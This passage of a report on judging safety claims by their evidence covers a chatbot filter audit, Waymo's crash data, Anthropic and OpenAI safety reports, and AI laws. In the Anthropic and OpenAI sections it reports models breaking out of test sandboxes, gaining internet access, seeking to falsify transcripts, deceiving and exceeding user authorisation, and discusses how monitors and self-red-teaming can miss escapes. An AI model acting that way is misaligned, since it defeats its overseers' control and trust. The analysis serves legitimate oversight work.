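0.05 × (0.97 × 0.05 + 0.03) ≈ 0.39%

This is still under 1%, and the company asks for the claim to be marked as supported. The logs refute the design premise that every request passes both filters, but they are evidence about routing, not independence, so the claim remains unresolved.

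The calculation shows what the auditor needs to find out. The word filter misses 5%, so the total stays below 1% only if fewer than a fifth of those misses also get past the classifier. Allowing for the traffic that skips it, the classifier must miss less than about 17.5% of what reaches it. The auditor has the company send the classifier only the requests that the word filter missed, and it misses 40% of them. Both filters turn out to be poor at recognising requests in languages other than English. The estimate becomes

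0.05 × (0.97 × 0.40 + 0.03) ≈ 2.1%

In 10,000 harmful requests, the word filter misses 500. Of these, 15 skip the classifier and 194 get past it, so 209 get through. The classifier's overall miss rate can still be 5%, because it misses a much smaller share of the requests that the word filter catches.

Finally, an outside team writes 1,000 harmful requests of its own, in the same mix of languages as the real traffic, and sends them through the live system. Of these, 24 (2.4%) get through, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 3.6%. The whole interval lies above 1%, so the claim fails. The company's 2.1% lies inside the interval, and the agreement counts as confirmation because the outside team used different requests and a different method. If none had got through, 299 requests would have been enough to support the claim, by the zero-failure formula.

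The claim register would change as follows, with the other fields left as they were.

| Date | Evidence added | Kind and strength | Estimate | Status | Open defeater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Separate tests, with a 5% miss rate for each filter; calculation assuming independence | Implementation, moderate for each filter; theory, weak for the joint claim | 0.25% | Unresolved | The filters may miss the same requests |
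| 4 September | Logs showing that 3% of traffic skips the classifier | Implementation, strong against the premise that all traffic passes both filters | 0.39% | Unresolved | The filters may miss the same requests |
| 11 September | Classifier misses 40% of what the word filter missed | Implementation, moderate against the claim | 2.1% | Refuted, on the company's own evidence | None; investigation sustained the earlier one |
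| 25 September | Outside test: 24 of 1,000 got through | Independent verification, strong against the claim | 2.4% (1.5% to 3.6%) | Refuted | None |

Every entry, including one with a bad verdict, expires when the company changes either filter or the routing, or when the mix of requests shifts noticeably. Suppose the company reroutes the old phone app and ships release 8. The August claim stays refuted, and the same claim about release 8 starts a new row as unresolved, because the outside team tested release 7. Rerouting the app also won't be enough, because even with no traffic skipping the classifier, the estimate is 0.05 × 0.40, or 2%. The company also has to deal with the languages that both filters handle badly.

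The company might prefer to weaken the claim to "fewer than 4% got through in August", which the outside test does support. But 4% can serve as a pass mark for release 8 only if the company sets it before the next test.

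## Safety reports from Waymo, Anthropic and OpenAI, sorted by kind of support

The chatbot company had one claim to settle and could run 1,000 tests to do it. Published safety arguments contain many claims at once, some based on counts of what happened and others on plans. We start with Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, because it has long-running records of harm in ordinary use and records for human drivers to compare them with. AI developers mostly lack both.

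### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's data page covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. For each kind of crash, Waymo compares its count with the number that average local drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes, a reduction of 94.82%, which implies about 58 crashes for human drivers (55 / 0.9482) and 3 for Waymo.

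| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The intervals, calculated here from the counts, account only for chance variation in Waymo's own numbers. In the first row, the interval for the true average runs from 0.6 crashes, which would produce three or more only 2.5% of the time, to 8.8, which would produce three or fewer equally rarely. Dividing both by 58 gives 1% and 15% of the human figure. The human figure adds little uncertainty because it comes from billions of miles.

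With only three events, a few doubtful cases could change the estimate. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report lists an incapacitating or fatal injury, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If two unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 91%, and the lower end of the interval to about 80%. So the data support "at least 80% fewer" more firmly than "95% fewer".

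The injury figure depends more on the benchmark. People don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo scales the human figure up. Without the adjustment, the estimate for human drivers would be about 696 injury crashes, and the reduction would be 74%. The adjusted human figure would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo's advantage to disappear.

Crashes and crashed vehicles are also easy to confuse. In 2022, American drivers had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A Waymo crash usually involves one Waymo car, so Waymo's crash rate should be compared with the human rate of crashed vehicles. Comparing it with the human rate of crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

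Which human drivers Waymo should be compared with is harder to settle. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' objection that comparing cars full of expensive sensors with an average fleet, including old cars and distracted drivers, mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo's breakdown by type of crash is evidence against this. Waymo says emergency braking roughly halves rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes, so braking alone would prevent only about an eighth of the total. Waymo's cars have 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes than human drivers, but 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, where braking systems help much less.

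That doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Waymo uses a simulated driver of roughly that kind (unimpaired, with eyes on the hazard) in its testing before release, but says it can't calculate a crash rate for real drivers like this because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Waymo states that no perfect comparison exists, that it has driven too few miles to report deaths separately, and that it leaves out freeways because it has driven too few miles on them. It adjusts for where in a city its cars drive but not for the time of day.

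The page also pools every software release. Suppose a new release has driven 10 million miles without a serious injury. At the human rate of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would average 2.1 such crashes over that distance and would have none about 12% of the time. It would take roughly 14 million miles without a serious injury to show that the release causes fewer serious injuries than human drivers do, and far more to show that it is no worse than the previous release.

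Waymo argues that even if cheap taxis lead people to travel more, overall driving would have to rise by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes. This is wrong as written. Suppose its cars add 10 million miles to a city's traffic, and every passenger would otherwise have taken the train. Driving might rise by only 1%, but at Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, there would be about seven more injury crashes. For the service to reduce injury crashes, about 18% of Waymo's miles (0.67 / 3.77) would have to replace human driving, assuming the average human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. That may well be happening, but the crash data don't show it, so "already making roads safer" is a stronger claim than "crashes less often per mile".

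### What outsiders have checked at Waymo

The most useful outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. IIHS took the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government, removed hundreds of duplicates, and judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. The interval for that reduction, by the same method as above, is roughly 59% to 75%.

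IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own 82%. But in San Francisco it found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, whereas Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two San Francisco figures cover different periods and different kinds of crash, so both may be right. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

Waymo's choice of headline outcomes deserves attention because Waymo looks best on the most severe ones. Waymo (2025) recorded in its release notes that it refocused the page on those outcomes in June 2025. It gave a good reason, that serious crashes matter more and drivers report them more completely, and figures for minor crashes can still be downloaded. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that, at 7.1 million miles, a study by Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer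 police-reported ones. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Infobae that such dashboards can work as public relations, playing down unusual cases and minor incidents.

IIHS used crash reports that the law requires, but relied on mileage that Waymo volunteers. An error in the mileage would affect Waymo's results and the outside check equally. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. If intersection crashes fall by a larger percentage than crashes overall, they make up a smaller share of the total. On Waymo's figures, they account for 39% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers (404 of 1,024) and 8% of Waymo's (15 of 183). The study found that its approach and the crash-rate studies "point the same way". But if Waymo had doubled its mileage by mistake, every share would stay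 the same, so the mix can't confirm the size of the reduction.

Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with its own data on more than 500,000 claims. It found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Waymo had only nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims (CleanTechnica, 2025), so the intervals are wide, at about 77% to 95% and 71% to 99%. Against drivers of recent cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, which partly answers the objection about old vehicles. Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* describes the study as a "non-paid partnership" between the two companies. Swiss Re used data that Waymo doesn't control, but it worked with Waymo to test Waymo's own claim.

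An earlier study with Swiss Re covered 3.8 million miles and found no bodily injury claims. Waymo's page still describes that result as having "completely eliminated" them, although the larger study found two.

Waymo (2024) went further and called the larger study "robust evidence that Waymo had no responsibility in the vast majority" of its collisions. A low number of insurance claims is evidence that Waymo is seldom liable. But a driver with a dented bumper may not file a claim, and two parties can share the blame. On its data page, Waymo gives a better reason for not publishing who was at fault, which is that fault is a legal determination.

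### The audit of Waymo's safety case

Waymo treats whether a car is safe enough to release as a separate question from how its predecessors performed. It makes the claim that a release is "safe enough" in its safety case, before the cars go out, and later uses crash data to check that judgement.

Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. By Waymo's account, the auditors examined how the company manages and assesses the programme, including how it writes claims and identifies evidence. They read policies and interviewed staff to see whether people applied them. They concluded that the programme follows a best-practice guide from AVSC, an industry group, and meets ISO 15026-2, the international standard on assurance cases.

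The audit therefore supports the claim that Waymo has a sound procedure for building a safety case and that its staff follow it. It doesn't establish that the evidence in the case is good or that the cars are safe. Haddon-Cave found the same limit in audits of military safety cases. An audit of procedure is still useful to a buyer who knows that it covers only procedure. Waymo wrote that TÜV SÜD's work "verifies over a decade of engineering rigor and operational excellence", but a review of policies and interviews can't verify that.

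TÜV SÜD also audited the programme through which staff give the cars extra information in unusual situations. The auditors spent several days on site watching the work, so this audit has somewhat better evidence of practice. TÜV SÜD found that the programme follows AVSC's guide. Waymo says on its data page that the audit shows the cars are "indeed autonomous", a claim that depends on how the industry defines the word.

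### Anthropic's reports on its own incidents

Anthropic's reports on its models' break-ins during tests in 2026 contain nothing comparable to Waymo's mileage data. Most of their claims rest on internal searches and tests, and the claims vary in strength.

The weakest claim was the explanation based on what the models believed, which Anthropic has since withdrawn. Few companies publicly weaken a claim while leaving the reported facts unchanged, and claim registers exist to record this sort of correction.

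The claim that the newly installed monitors reliably catch these behaviours has better support, but the July incidents are only three kinds of case, however many times Anthropic replayed them. Even if they were a random sample of future incidents, catching all three would rule out only miss rates above about 63% at 95% confidence (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). They are not a random sample, because Anthropic already knew about them when it ran the tests. The evidence supports the claim that the monitors would have caught the July behaviours, but not the broader claim that they catch break-ins.

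Anthropic's promise to give outside reviewers private versions of its risk reports counts only as support by design until a named reviewer has examined a particular report.

### OpenAI's plan for safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, describes what a safety case should contain but does not present one. OpenAI argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its instructions or its developer's intentions.

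OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework. It acknowledges that rigorous safety cases will be harder to make for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. A register should therefore list the September document as a plan.

Training resumed three days later, on 1 October, with added safeguards, according to Singh in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Singh reports that OpenAI had halted work on its most capable models after one of them used a misconfiguration to gain limited internet access. An auditor should ask which document, if any, covered the resumed runs.

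By 18 November, the wording had changed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company has "introduced new processes such as safety cases" and requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. This is now a claim that the processes exist. A finished safety case for a named training run, with its approval date, would support that claim, but a description of the process would not.

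Other claims in the November post rest on different kinds of support. OpenAI writes that it now considers it responsible to train frontier models only without live internet access, which is a policy. It says it enforces this policy with sandboxes that limit what a model may do, virtual machines that separate the work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary around the whole cluster. It also has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out. These tests have a clear advantage over a fixed script because the attackers are as capable as the models the sandbox has to contain. But the attackers are also the models whose good behaviour is in doubt, and if one found a way out and didn't report it, the test would wrongly show no escape.

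According to Singh, METR and Redwood Research said on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. This shows that the outside testers had enough access to find faults that OpenAI had missed or not yet repaired. It doesn't refute the claim that training has no internet access, because a vulnerability can exist without a model having escaped. The next useful evidence would be a list of the vulnerabilities with the date OpenAI repaired each one.

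OpenAI claims to monitor "most" internal and external deployment settings, including every internal one in which models use tools. By saying "most", OpenAI acknowledges that some settings aren't covered, which is more precise than a general statement that it monitors its models. Since July's failure happened in evaluations, where the monitor wasn't running, the first question is whether evaluations are among the settings left out.

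OpenAI also relies on layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others can prevent harm or raise an alarm. This works only if the layers don't fail together, and in the July break-out the sandbox failed during tests that had no monitoring. According to the post, the company's Safety Advisory Group "may" conduct a review, which doesn't commit OpenAI to one in any particular case.

OpenAI distinguished its security requirements for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, from how far it had met them. It wrote in August that all work with Astra models required its strictest security safeguards, that some training and evaluations met them, and that a significant number of workloads remained paused until they did. This showed that implementation lagged behind design, but not how many workloads met the safeguards or how many were paused.

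OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and then restored limited access. Passing the pre-deployment tests was therefore weaker support for a model's safety than it seemed, at least for models that work for long periods without supervision.

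Later tests led OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. A test that can lead a company to cancel a product is better evidence than one that has never stopped anything. Thezvi thinks OpenAI's plan for safety cases would be far better than current practice but doubts it would be enough.

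The newest proposal is the least specific. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that OpenAI wants developers to show that their safeguards are adequate at successive thresholds of ability, starting with how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI left open both the threshold and the standard for passing, so no company can fail the check until someone sets them.

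### The claims side by side

The strength ratings in this table are judgements, and another auditor might move some of them by a step.

| Claim | Kind and strength of support | Evidence cited | Outside check | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than local drivers | Implementation, strong | 183 crashes against 1,024 expected | IIHS found 81% fewer over a shorter period | Waymo supplies the mileage; all releases pooled |
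| Waymo has 95% fewer serious-injury crashes | Implementation, strong for a large reduction, weak for the exact figure | 3 crashes against 58 expected | Others can recount from public crash reports | Few events; some police reports missing |
| Each Waymo release is safe enough | Design and internal tests | The safety case | TÜV SÜD audited the process | The audit didn't test whether the case is right |
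| Anthropic's new monitors catch the July behaviours | Implementation, moderate | Tests on three incidents | Anthropic ran these tests itself | Unfamiliar kinds of incident |
| OpenAI trains frontier models without internet access | Design and implementation, moderate | Sandboxes, network boundaries, attacks by its own models | METR and Redwood Research found new vulnerabilities | Whether OpenAI has repaired them |
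| OpenAI's layers back each other up | Theory, weak | The argument that one layer can catch another's failure | None cited | Whether the layers fail together |
| OpenAI uses safety cases in training | Planned in September, in place by November on its own account | A description of the process | None cited | A finished case for a named run |

Waymo's two crash claims are the only rows with outcome data from ordinary use. These data are possible because crashes are common enough to count, the law requires companies to report them, and people have driven the same streets long enough to provide a benchmark. Even so, IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other driverless car companies report their crashes but not their miles.

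AI developers are now in a similar position to those other car companies. Singh reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but we can't calculate a rate from that count without knowing how much the agents were doing. Anthropic's six break-ins in about 141,000 test runs do give a rate, but for tests rather than ordinary use. If companies published unauthorised actions per million agent tasks, with a shared definition of "unauthorised", outsiders could see whether safeguards were improving from one model to the next. They would also need a benchmark, such as how often human contractors with the same access exceed their instructions, and nobody appears to have measured that.

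The worst outcomes can't be counted this way. Showing with 95% confidence that a company's models have no more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would take 299 years without one, and the models would change many times in that period. Claims about such risks have to rest on proofs, designs and tests of the safeguards, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's do. Waymo's claim about deaths also relies on tests for now. In simulations of fatal Arizona crashes, its cars avoided every crash when they replaced the driver who caused it, and 82% when they replaced the other driver. These results apply only to the simulator until Waymo has driven enough miles to compare deaths on real roads.

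## What laws, standards and regulators require

Outsiders can count Waymo's crashes because federal rules require driverless car companies to report them. Rules for AI developers mostly require documents instead, such as a plan for managing risks or a summary of the developer's own tests. These rules differ in whether the company has to follow its plan and whether anyone outside the company has to review the documents. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026.

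| Instrument | Kind of support it demands | Who checks | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Design, and implementation in the form of signed test reports | The provider itself for most uses; an approved outside body for some | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models, with its code of practice | Implementation, mainly tests of the model; outside tests for the riskiest models, with exceptions | The developer, outside evaluators and the European Commission | Duties since August 2025; Commission's powers since August 2026 |
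| California SB 53 | Design, plus a duty to follow it | The developer; the state can enforce | January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | None, because taking part is voluntary | Organisations that the state designates | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | None; it regulates auditors | A state registry | 1 January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Design, plus a duty to follow it | The developer; a new state office can add rules | 1 January 2027 |
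| Illinois SB 315 | Design and implementation, plus independent verification that the company complies | An outside auditor, every year | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| White House accord | Promises of internal controls and an outside auditor | Whoever the company hires | 29 September 2026; voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Design, then implementation, of a management system | A certification body | 2023; voluntary |
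| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No particular kind | Nobody | 2023; voluntary |
| SR 26-2, for US banks | Theory and design, then implementation | Staff or outsiders whom the bank chooses | 17 April 2026; not binding |
| US ban on deceptive advertising | Whatever evidence the claim needs, before the company makes it | The Federal Trade Commission, afterwards | Already in force |

Nothing in the table requires a mathematical proof.

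### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job or loan applicants. Before selling one, the provider (usually the company that developed it) has to write technical documentation covering the system's design, data and testing. This must include test logs and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. An auditor should therefore find evidence of implementation as well as design in the documentation.

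For most high-risk uses, only the provider has to review a system's documentation before the sale. Under a procedure called internal control, the provider checks its own quality management, compares the documentation with the Act and declares that the system conforms. Authorities can demand the documentation later.

A "notified body", an independent organisation approved by a government, makes the assessment in fewer cases. These include face recognition and other biometric systems whose provider has not fully applied the official technical standards, and AI in products such as medical devices that already need an outside assessment. The notified body can run its own tests if it finds the provider's tests inadequate and, as a last resort, obtain access to the trained model. A claim that a system "conforms to the EU AI Act" can therefore rest on a self-assessment or a fairly deep outside check.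 Buyers can tell which from the CE mark, the European conformity label, because a notified body's identification number must follow the mark if one made the assessment.

The EU's high-risk AI rules were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. Until the rules apply, a company that advertises compliance with them is describing its preparations.

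Separate duties already cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie most chatbots. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them for large-scale risks. Signatories to the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, are expected to bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as test the model themselves. They can skip the outside evaluators if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. They can also do so if they searched early enough and found no qualified evaluators, but they must then account for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk.

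The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but the company decides which evaluators are qualified. A safety report that relies on either exception should say which one, or readers may assume that outsiders tested the model.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself when a company's documents don't settle a question. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. In law, this power goes further than any audit in the table, because the regulator chooses the question and the company can't end the contract. A register should list it as design until there is a finished evaluation to cite.

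### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The duties to implement and comply matter more than the duty to publish, because they make departing from the framework a violation. New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to implement, publish and adhere to their frameworks from January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act, so New York may later specify what evidence it requires.

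Illinois requires an annual outside audit of whether a company follows its own framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this requirement as a first, with no equivalent in California or New York.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, covers companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All of them have duties such as publishing a transparency report with each new model. From 2028, those with annual revenue above $500 million, which the Act calls large developers, must also publish and follow a framework, and hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency reports. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer pays the auditor,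 but the fee can't depend on the result. The audit report must describe any material departures from the requirements, the methods and information the auditor used, and the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Compulsory publication largely prevents companies from commissioning several audits and releasing only the best one. A company could still pay for private trial audits first, but it has to publish the official one. The Act doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, a safeguard that other fields use.

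The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The audit provisions do not specify who decides what is reasonably necessary if the company and the auditor disagree. Officials might see no more than the public does, because the Act gives them the redacted report. However, another section exempts unredacted copies held by officials from public-records requests, so the legislature seems to have expected officials to receive some.

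Under Illinois SB 315, an auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, but doesn't have to test a model or judge whether the framework is strong enough. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Act as a step from transparency to verification, which is right only about the company's compliance. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten topics, such as setting danger thresholds, securing model weights and using third parties to assess risk. A company that sets a loose threshold and sticks to it could get a clean report. TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo's safety case programme had the same limit. A register entry based on an Illinois audit should therefore read "independently verified: the company followed its framework", and a separate row should cover whether the framework is adequate.

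Some required disclosures could help outsiders check developers' claims. Before or when it releases a model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far third-party evaluators took part. These disclosures must be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims".

The penalties are small. According to Latham & Watkins, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can pursue them. Brundage and colleagues expect a single moderate-assurance audit to cost about $1 million, and $3 million is less than 0.6% of the annual revenue of any company that needs an audit. Companies that comply will probably do so because of their reputations and contracts.

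The Act also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours, but its definition is narrow. It covers death or injury caused by theft of model weights, tampering with them or loss of control of a model, as well as harm from a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage). As far as anyone has reported, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fits none of these categories. A fourth category covers models that use deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether this applies to OpenAI's agents, which had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts during a test of hacking, not deception. Either way, outsiders won't be able to use the number of reports under the Act to work out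 the rate of unauthorised actions, which is missing from AI safety data.

### Who may call themselves an auditor

California's SB 813, which the governor approved in September 2026, regulates the organisations that assess AI companies (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It instructs a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations". Candidates must show technical expertise, disclose the benchmarks and methods they plan to use, and be operationally independent of the companies they assess. The agency must also write procedures for suspending them, for example for misleading audit reports or cybersecurity lapses. Until the criteria exist, no company can truthfully claim that a state-designated organisation has assessed it.

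Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the scheme voluntary, and the text confirms that no developer has to hire one of these organisations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the scheme is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This is sensible because companies would have a strong incentive to choose lenient auditors if an audit could settle the case in their favour, and little reason to pay for an audit if it counted for nothing.

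From January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells certain AI audits in California to register. Registered auditors must not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and the public can report misconduct to the state. Registration will let customers see who is accountable, but it doesn't test auditors' skill. Illinois's audits begin a year earlier. Its law requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but not a licence, so its first auditors may include firms that no state agency has vetted.

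Congress could override some of this. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would have stopped states from adding their own duties on incident reports, outside audits and risk disclosure. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), one of its sponsors published an outline in November under which stronger state laws would survive. The full text of that version wasn't yet public. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that, as of 2 December, states were still acting without a comprehensive federal law.

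States don't always move towards requiring more evidence. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one based mainly on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC said the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

At the federal level, there is only a promise that nobody can enforce in court. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company that cites the accord has shown that it made a commitment. The first evidence that it kept the commitment would be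 the auditor's report, if the company publishes one.

### Certificates, frameworks and bank guidance

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it corrects mistakes. An outside body certifies the organisation in two stages. In the first, the auditors review the documents and judge whether the organisation is ready. In the second, they look for evidence that people work as the documents describe. This loosely resembles the step from a Type 1 to a Type 2 report. Shorter audits follow each year, and the certificate normally has to be renewed after three years.

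The certificate applies to the organisation, so a certified company can still release a model that gives dangerous answers. It may also cover less than the company's advertising suggests, such as only one product line or office. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certification bodies, including their auditors' competence. It makes certificates from different bodies easier to compare, but it doesn't change what they certify.

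NIST's AI Risk Management Framework groups its advice under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage). It recommends involving independent assessors, or internal experts who didn't build the system, in regular assessments. The framework has no official certification, so a company's claim to be "aligned with the NIST framework" is a self-description unless a named outsider has checked it.

Banks have the most developed practice of checking models, and in 2026 their regulators loosened their guidance on it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, which had applied since 2011. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, divides model validation into three parts that correspond closely to kinds of evidence. Reviewers examine whether the design, assumptions and choice of data make sense, which the guidance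 calls conceptual soundness. They compare the model's outputs with what happened. They also keep monitoring the model, because conditions change. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default and 5% do. A review of the design might find nothing wrong, but the comparison with outcomes would expose the error.

The guidance also describes "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to get something changed. Without that standing, a reviewer can document a fault but may not be able to get the model fixed. These reviewers can be the bank's own employees, so effective challenge isn't independent verification.

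SR 26-2 is not binding, and the regulators state that they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank estimates default risk with a statistical model and uses an AI agent to read the application and draft a decision, the guidance covers the statistical model but leaves the agent, which is harder to validate, to the bank's general risk management. The agencies plan to request information about generative and agentic AI, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

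The guidance excludes agents, which is defensible because comparing outputs with outcomes is hard when a system does a different task each time. But a bank therefore can't cite the guidance to support any claim about its agents.

### Workado's 98%

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company for a claim that lacks evidence, even if no AI law covers the product. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, advertised as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose content. The claim covered more kinds of text than the evidence did. The model had been tuned only for academic writing, whereas Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing text.

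The FTC describes the 53% figure in two ways. Its press release says the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose content, and an FTC official compared the tool to a coin toss. The FTC's analysis in the Federal Register, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), says the tool was 53% accurate on non-academic text written by AI. If the analysis is right, the tool missed 47% of such text, and the figure doesn't show how often it labeled human writing as AI-written. If it did so 1% of the time, its accuracy on an equal mix of human and AI text would be (53 + 99) / 2, or 76%. If it did so 47% of the time, its accuracy would be 53%. Neither description supports the advertised 98%, but a customer deciding whether to accuse a student would need to know which one is right.

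Workado settled, and the FTC approved the final order 3–0. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025) gives the date as 28 August 2025. The order forbids Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and requires it to keep that evidence. According to the Federal Register analysis of the proposed order, the evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness", and Workado must post a description of it on the page within a day of making a claim, which amounts to a short public claim register. Each breach can cost up to $53,088.

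The order does not require an outside test, so Workado could rely on its own testing if that testing were sound. The order binds only Workado, and a settlement isn't a court's finding that the allegations were true. But the underlying ban on deceptive claims also applies to other companies that advertise in the United States.

A related Illinois rule bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This test is weaker than Workado's because it doesn't explicitly require evidence in advance. Anthropic's belief that its test environments were offline was sincere but wrong. If a company published such a belief and it counted as a statement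 about managing catastrophic risk, a court would have to decide whether the belief was reasonable.

### How much evidence a rule needs

The Workado case requires a company to have evidence for its claims. Some people want lawmakers to meet a similar standard before they regulate AI. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill argued that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models.

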